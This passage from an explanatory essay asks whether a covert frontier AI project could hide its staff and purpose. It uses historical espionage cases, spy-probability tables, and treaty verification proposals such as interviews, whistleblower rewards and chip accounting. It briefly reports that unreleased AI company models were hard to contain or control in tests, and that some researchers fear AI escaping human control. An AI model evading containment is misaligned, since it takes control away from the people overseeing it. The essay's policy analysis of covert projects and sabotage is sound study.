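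Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Hess (2026) reports in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* that in October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to Ding.

So the court found that Ding was a thief, but not that he was a spy. The ruling called his thefts "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, yet they went on for about eleven months at one of the world's most technically skilled companies. Level 3's software for detecting files leaving the company should catch this kind of theft, but it would not catch a researcher who memorised a training method and described it to a new employer. Prosecutors would also struggle to prove it. Court cases therefore probably show only a small part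 of what companies lose.

### Employees who speak out

Employees also disclose things on purpose, often because they are worried. On 24 November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that both companies had internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models had been hard to contain or control in tests. It also reported that many employees no longer believed their company could release its strongest models safely, and that staff were debating whether to keep future ones internal.

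That revealed the existence of unreleased models and something about the companies' progress, but nothing about how to build them. A rival government might still find that information very useful. In 1945, Soviet leaders wanted to know both how the bomb worked and how close the Americans were to testing it.

Four months earlier, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had asked the US government, in the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter gave away no technical secrets, but it shows that many people in the industry are willing to take a public position on whether their own work is going too fast. Manhattan Project scientists had similar arguments, but they did not have them in public before Hiroshima.

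Insiders who thought their organisation was doing wrong also played a large part in the scandals Grimes studied. Staff who fear their AI company's products have a reason to talk that has nothing to do with money or foreign loyalties. RAND's level 2 includes protected channels for whistleblowers. These may help by giving worried employees someone to tell besides a journalist, but only if managers act on what they hear.

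### Have foreign spies already got in?

*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), written for the firm Gladstone AI, says that Chinese intelligence has "almost certainly" penetrated every leading American AI company. Harris and Harris interviewed more than 100 people over a year, including AI researchers, former intelligence officers and special forces soldiers. One researcher told them of a joke that his company was the leading Chinese AI lab, because China was probably spying on all of its work.

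A former OpenAI researcher described two security flaws. One could have given users access to the company's most valuable weights, and the other would have let any employee copy weights from its servers unnoticed. He said managers knew about both flaws and left them unaddressed for months. Harris and Harris add that friends in the industry were telling them about secret training runs as early as 2020, when they were independent researchers.

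Most of the interviewees are anonymous, so readers can't check what they said. The two flaws show that someone could have stolen weights, but not that anyone did. The claim about penetration relies heavily on the opinion of a former defence official with counterintelligence experience, who may have known more than he could say.

Still, if "penetrated" means that each company has at least one agent, the claim is quite plausible. At the rate of spying known from Los Alamos, a group of 1,000 researchers would have a 98 per cent chance of including at least one spy within three years. Harris and Harris go much further and advise Americans to assume that China knows all the companies' algorithmic secrets, but one agent in a company with tents would not learn them all. Outsiders also cannot infer theft just because a Chinese model uses efficient methods, since DeepSeek published several of its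 own.

The security they propose is close to RAND's top two levels. Investigators would ask employees where they have travelled and where their relatives live, monitor their communications, and inspect their personal phones and laptops. They would ask about relatives because former intelligence officials told the pair that China pressures researchers abroad by threatening the jobs, healthcare or freedom of family members at home.

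Harris and Harris admit that such measures would slow research and frustrate researchers. They think losing to China because of excessive security would be as bad as losing because of theft. They want the government to help pay for tools that make secure work less cumbersome.

### Who would have to be isolated

Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, told AI Frontiers that top engineers would join a startup if told "they have to go live in rural North Dakota". The Manhattan Project partly supports this, since workers left Hanford in large numbers and Russell McNutt refused to move to Oak Ridge. Leading physicists did move to Los Alamos, but they did so during a war, and no rival company was offering them large sums to do the same work elsewhere.

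Departures would also be a security problem. An engineer who leaves for a startup takes years of insights along and will remember them despite a non-disclosure agreement. Strict rules could therefore spread secrets by driving people to leave, even if they protect those secrets among the remaining staff.

Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 report, replied that the highest level of security would not require a whole company to work behind a fence. Most work at an AI company doesn't require direct access to the weights of its best model, so the strictest rules would apply only to small groups. He also thinks a project would need that level only to withstand the top-priority operations of a very capable state.

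This works well for weights but less well for insights. Nevo also co-wrote the 2026 report, which concludes that protecting insights requires broader restrictions on daily work. To improve a training method, an engineer has to know the method but doesn't have to open the finished model's weights. A company could still exempt its sales staff, lawyers and many of its programmers from these restrictions. The researchers it could not exempt are the ones startups most want to hire.

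Nationality makes the choice harder. By one measure that AI Frontiers cites, nearly half of the world's top AI researchers come from China, and a senior researcher told Harris and Harris that well over half of those at leading American companies were born abroad. Level 5 would restrict the most sensitive insights to people with one country's clearance. Harris and Harris want to vet and hire foreign researchers by expanding a scheme American national laboratories already use. A ban on foreigners at Los Alamos would have kept out Fuchs, but also the Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who advised the laboratory. It would not have kept out the other three known spies there, who were American.

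## Could the staff of a frontier AI effort be kept secret?

AI companies today hide their methods and unreleased models, but much of their staff is easy to identify. An effort that was breaking an international ban, or that feared sabotage, would also have to hide what its staff were doing. The argument that it would fail has four premises:

1. The effort needs at least hundreds of people with rare skills.
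2. Outsiders can notice when someone recruits these people, or when they disappear from view.
3. Over the years the work takes, at least one of them is likely to talk, defect or become a foreign agent.
4. A rival government can tell a true report from noise, and can do so in time to act.

If all four are true, a rival will probably learn of the effort's existence and purpose in time to respond, even if it learns none of the methods. It may not need an informant, because a group of missing researchers could be enough to start an investigation. But the argument fails if the rival never believes the evidence, or believes it too late.

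### Hundreds of people with rare skills

DeepSeek credited about 200 people for its V3 model, and matching the best models of 2026 would probably take a larger team. The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI Surge Capacity* (2025) found that the US government's AI teams are typically small and overextended, and that the vast majority of American AI security specialists work outside government. The same is surely true of people who train frontier models. A secret government project would therefore have to recruit from companies and universities, as Groves did.

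A covert team would need fewer people with rare skills if it could use methods that others had invented. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) describes a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development, delaying superintelligence (AI that outperforms the best human experts in every field) from 2030 to 2040. Its recommended policy, Plan A, would make almost all AI research public (Hamamoto, *What Is AI 2040?*, 2026). This would make it harder for a company to hide a dangerous method, but a covert team could read the research too. The team would still need engineers to make the methods work on thousands of chips, though such engineers are probably easier to find than people who can invent the methods.

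The plan is meant to limit this problem by having governments rely for progress on bigger data centres, which officials can switch off, rather than on better algorithms, which they can't recall. A covert team would then gain little from the published methods unless it also had a great many chips.

Automation could also shrink the team from the hundreds of skilled people a frontier effort needs in 2026 to perhaps a few dozen within a few years. Construction workers would be harder to do without. Harris and Harris think an American superintelligence project would need a new data centre with security built in from the start.

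### Noticing that they have gone

Georgy Flyorov inferred the American bomb project from a gap in the physics journals. A ban on frontier AI research would make this kind of inference much harder. Thousands of researchers would stop publishing and change jobs at about the same time, so the few hundred who had joined a secret project would not stand out.

Investigators could instead ask each researcher where they now worked. If 20,000 people are worth checking, interviewing each one once a year would take about 400 interviews a week, which is a lot of work but feasible. Scher proposes such interviews and notes that Chemical Weapons Convention inspectors already have the right to question a facility's staff. He also suggests that intelligence agencies search financial records for hiring and chip rentals.

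A government could give each member of its secret team a false job, much as Soviet institutes had cover stories, but it would need several hundred of these jobs, with employers and colleagues to vouch for them. Real jobs at a real company would be much easier to arrange.

Without a ban, missing researchers would stand out more. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) consider an American project in a desert compound and say that a large fraction of its top researchers would necessarily be Chinese nationals. The Chinese government would notice hundreds of its citizens disappearing with little need for spies, since many of them would have parents and old classmates in China.

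Hendrycks and colleagues add that satellites could easily observe the compound. Data centres are already fairly easy to find, at least in the United States. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, the research group Epoch AI maps them from satellite images, building permits and other local records.

### Whether someone would talk

A team of 200 would have a 55 per cent chance of including a spy within three years if spies were as common as at Los Alamos, but less than a 1 per cent chance if they were as rare as in the rest of the Manhattan Project. The number of people who know the secret therefore matters less than who they are and whether a foreign intelligence service can reach them.

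Novouralsk, with its hidden centrifuges, is the best historical evidence that a skilled workforce can keep quiet, but Western intelligence officers had almost no way to meet anyone who worked there. A government that wanted the same result with AI researchers would have to stop them from travelling and control whom they talked to, starting before they learned anything important.

A covert project would also have to control its researchers' devices. Hendrycks and colleagues think that a single undiscovered flaw in the iPhone, or in the workplace messaging service Slack, would be enough to spy on AI projects at most companies. A rival could then learn the secret without anyone betraying it. The project could ban both products, but its researchers would lose tools they are used to.

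AI could make spying harder. In *Espionage in Our AI Future*, an article in a CIA journal, Mulligan (2026) notes that researchers have tried to predict crime with AI. Counterintelligence services could use the same tools to predict where foreign officers will meet their agents. Mulligan, who once served as a CIA officer abroad, still expects human agents to become more important, partly because AI may make electronic communications less secure.

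Staff also need a reason to talk. Officials running a covert AI project could tell their staff that a rival was cheating too, as the KGB told Biopreparat's scientists, and the staff could not check the claim. On the other hand, some AI researchers fear that what they are building might escape human control, a fear few centrifuge builders can have had about their machines.

### Telling a true report from noise

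Intelligence agencies have often drawn the wrong conclusion from good evidence. American analysts dismissed the evidence from the Bitterfeld calcium shipments, and Beria suspected that accurate reports from his own spies were a trap. The United States and Britain made the opposite mistake when they invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons that did not exist.

Mulligan expects AI to flood the world with disinformation and noise. A government with a covert project could add to it by fabricating reports of a dozen other projects, with forged documents and imaginary staff. Its rival might then dismiss a true report along with the false ones.

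One remedy is to wait for a second source, as when Theodore Hall's account of implosion supported Klaus Fuchs's. But waiting delays any response, and responding also takes time. The table shows how much these delays matter for a three-year project, assuming that spies appear independently and at the Los Alamos rate.

| What the rival needs | Chance with 200 people | Chance with 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|
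| One agent at any time | 55% | 98% |
| One agent at least a year before the end | 41% | 93% |
| Two agents at any time | 19% | 91% |
| Two agents at least a year before the end | 10% | 75% |

If faster AI progress let the work finish in one year, the chance of at least one agent among the staff would fall to 74 per cent for a project of 1,000 people and 23 per cent for one of 200. A cautious rival would still probably detect the larger project but would usually miss the smaller one.

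A year's warning may not be enough. Vladimir Pasechnik was about as good a witness as anyone could hope for, yet at least fourteen months passed between his defection and the first foreign visit to Biopreparat, with much of that time spent on diplomacy.

Hendrycks and colleagues think a rival would have quicker options than diplomacy. They predict that any state that tries to dominate others through AI will provoke sabotage, and that the threat of sabotage will deter most attempts. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A rival would begin with espionage. It could then secretly corrupt a training run, attack a data centre's cooling or power supply, and eventually bomb the data centre.

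The early steps require less certainty than the later ones. A government would want excellent evidence before bombing a building in another country, but it might risk a quiet cyberattack on a strong suspicion. Training runs are unpredictable even when nobody interferes, so the victim might blame the effects on an ordinary fault. An insider with access to the training data or the model weights could damage them as well as pass on information.

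Some Americans already want to prepare for the last step. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, describes a September report in which a former national security adviser from the Obama years calls on the United States to begin drills in response to China's AI development.

In 1945 the Soviet Union knew a great deal about the Manhattan Project but had no realistic way to stop it, so it used the information to build its own bomb. A rival today could likewise respond to a secret AI effort by speeding up its own work, which would defeat the purpose of a ban.

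Deterrence by sabotage can also endanger people who have nothing to hide. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that rumours alone could make a state fear that its rival was about to take a dangerous gamble. They expect spies to find out a great deal, but not to be right every time. They therefore want states to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, so that no state has to rely on espionage alone when deciding whether to attack.

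### What the verification proposals expect from people

Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that any treaty to halt AI would work, because states could not verify that others were complying. Several researchers have tried to find ways for states to do so.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification for rules on large-scale AI, meaning the use of thousands of chips for several months. Three rely on technology, such as devices that intercept data passing between chips, or security features built into the chips themselves. The other three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and the work of national intelligence agencies.

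Baker and colleagues think each layer could verify compliance by itself if states fully developed it. This seems optimistic for the three layers that rely on people, and Baker and colleagues also call the effectiveness of those layers unclear. A whistleblower programme depends on how many people are involved in the cheating and how loyal they are, and interviews depend on how well those people can lie.

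However, the methods that rely on people could be ready sooner. Inspectors could start interviewing researchers with little preparation, but cheats could evade the technical methods until engineers had made substantial progress on them. If governments signed an agreement in the next year or two, they would have to rely heavily on the staff of AI projects to reveal violations.

Scher lists 28 ways to check compliance with a ban on certain AI research, using a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, as his starting point. Eight of the 28 are for covert projects:

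- secure channels and rewards for whistleblowers
- intelligence work against known suspects
- intelligence work to find unknown ones
- interviews with researchers and officials
- international search warrants and inspections
- public statements by leaders that taking part is a serious offence, even under orders
- polygraphs and other lie detection
- sting operations

Every item on this list depends at least partly on people. Inspectors could sometimes pose as recruiters for secret projects. Such stings might do more good by deterring recruits than by catching them, because a researcher who received a genuine offer would have to wonder whether it was a trap.

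Other measures have weak records. Scher notes that scientists have not established that polygraphs are reliable for screening staff, though the CIA and NSA require them. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, but no government has ever used this right.

Scher also thinks AI research is harder to detect than past weapons programmes, because its only conspicuous inputs are data centres and chips, and it needs relatively few chips. This does not really contradict Hendrycks and colleagues, who expect satellites to find a superintelligence project easily, because they have enormous data centres in mind, while Scher also worries about a small group testing ideas on a few machines. A covert project could begin with such a group, but it would probably need something like those enormous data centres later.

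### How many chips a covert project could hide

The AI Futures Project estimates an 80 per cent chance that China could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power for a covert project without giving the Americans unambiguous evidence. The estimate assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before signing an agreement, and that both China's cheating and America's checking are competent.

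The middle of the estimate is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. Hamamoto's figures imply a price of about $10,000 each, or around $15 billion in total. So even a tiny share of the world's computing power would take a lot of people to buy, move, install and maintain. The project's staff have also worked through a case in which China hides its data centre under a hydroelectric dam, and they think the concealment would probably fail.

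The estimate measures how many chips a government could divert, before allowing for the chance that someone later finds them. It does not measure how long the staff could keep quiet, but the plan does assume that some people will come forward. Under the plan, governments first ask owners to declare their chips, and use satellite images to find some of the rest. To find the last 0.5 per cent of the world's chips, they offer money and a legal amnesty to anyone who reports them. By 2040 they also have reliable lie detectors. Members of the project think inspectors would very likely find a large covert effort even without lie detectors, though they are less sure.

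A covert project with so few chips would progress slowly. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, puts the hidden share at 1.5 per cent and reports that a covert project with that many chips would need more than ten years to build an AI that gave its owner a decisive advantage. Rodriguez and Cox also write that a project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with open projects.

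The longer a team must keep a secret, the more likely it is to include a spy. At the Los Alamos rate, the chance of at least one spy among 200 people rises from 55 per cent over three years to 93 per cent over ten. At the rate for the rest of the Manhattan Project, the ten-year chance would be only 3 per cent. Chip controls that prolong a project therefore help informants as well as inspectors, provided that a foreign service can reach the staff.

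The discovery of a far more efficient way to train AI could change this calculation, because a covert project could then need fewer chips and finish sooner. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement raised a harder case, in which American and Chinese officials work inside each other's laboratories. Both governments would then learn of the discovery, and each could secretly use it.

### Open and closed states

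An effort's chances of staying secret also depend on which country it is in. Staff can resign, travel and talk to journalists in an open state, but a closed state can stop them. An international agreement may also protect informants, for example by giving them a safe way to report and a home abroad. The table gives a judgement of how well a team of several hundred could hide its existence and purpose for three years.

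| State | No agreement | Agreement that protects informants |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Poor: staff talk to the press, leave for other jobs or become foreign agents | Very poor: staff also have a legal and perhaps well-paid way to report |
| Closed | Best: outsiders depend on satellites, hacking and the occasional defector | Uncertain: depends on whether staff can reach an inspector and get their families out |

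The United States was an open state, but it kept the purpose of the Manhattan Project from most of the public for three years. It was helped by a world war, a cooperative press and a workforce that mostly did not know what it was making. An American AI project in peacetime would have at most the last of these advantages. In November 2026 employees were already telling reporters about unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI.

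An agreement would make secrecy harder still, but it would need support from national law. Otherwise, an American who told an international inspector about a secret government project could be prosecuted for espionage. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping such reports private and limiting them to possible violations, which might make the reports easier for governments to accept.

A closed state without an agreement is in much the same position as the Soviet Union in the 1950s. Its rivals could probably find its largest buildings but might learn very little about the work inside. It could hold its researchers' passports, as one Chinese company has reportedly done, and treat any contact with foreigners as suspicious. But its AI researchers would know much more about the outside world than a technician at Novouralsk did, and many would have friends abroad.

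An agreement would probably make the greatest difference in a closed state, because inspectors could meet people whom foreign officers otherwise could not. Scher suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Including families matters because a government can punish the relatives a defector leaves behind, and a careful government would choose staff with children and elderly parents. Financial rewards could also help. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, offers whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

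Talking could still be very dangerous. Scher suggests that a researcher's own government might oversee interviews to prevent misconduct by the inspectors, but few people would report a secret project in front of an official from the state that runs it. Baker and colleagues mention that a verification office could hire interviewers from third countries, which might make the meeting less hostile, but the official would still be present.

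Informants also have to trust whoever receives their report. Ana Montes, an American intelligence analyst who spied for Cuba, had access to the identities of American covert agents. One spy like her in an inspection office could expose every whistleblower who had reported to it.

All this may remain hypothetical. Hamamoto reports that Plan A's writers give it only a 3 to 15 per cent chance and think an unrestrained race is more likely.

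### A team inside a known company

A government or a company could avoid many of these problems by leaving its researchers where they are. They would keep their jobs, homes and online profiles, and hide only what they were working on. In a company the size of Anthropic, a team of 100 would be about 2 per cent of the staff.

Biopreparat hid weapons work behind civilian research, and AI may suit this kind of cover even better. Under a ban on training stronger models, a company could still run its existing ones for customers, so it would have a good reason to employ AI engineers and own large numbers of chips. Its data centres' heat and power use would show that the chips were running, as expected, but it would be hard to tell from satellite images whether they were serving customers or training a forbidden model.

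Colleagues would be a greater threat to secrecy than satellites. OpenAI's "tents" show that a company can keep one team's work from another, but staff would still notice if some people never discussed their work and always got the chips they asked for. Gossip about secret training runs has also reached outsiders, as Harris and Harris reported.

Scher proposes different measures for companies that openly do related work. Inspectors could have permanent offices there, as they have had at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. AI systems could read the companies' code and report anything that looked like forbidden research, without showing the rest to human inspectors. Inspectors could also test the companies' models for unexplained improvements.

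He also suggests that five or more employees from different divisions regularly sign a statement that no forbidden research is under way. Signers who lied would be at risk, but compartmentalization could make honest statements worthless by keeping the signers ignorant, as it would have for most of the Soviet scientists on Problem 5. The company should therefore not choose who signs. Inspectors would do better to pick people who assign the chips, pay the staff or maintain the shared code, because a secret team would have to deceive those people every week.

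A large training run would be hard to hide from such people, since it would take thousands of chips away from paying customers for months. Small experiments would be much easier to conceal, because many need only a handful of chips, which a few engineers could use without anyone noticing.
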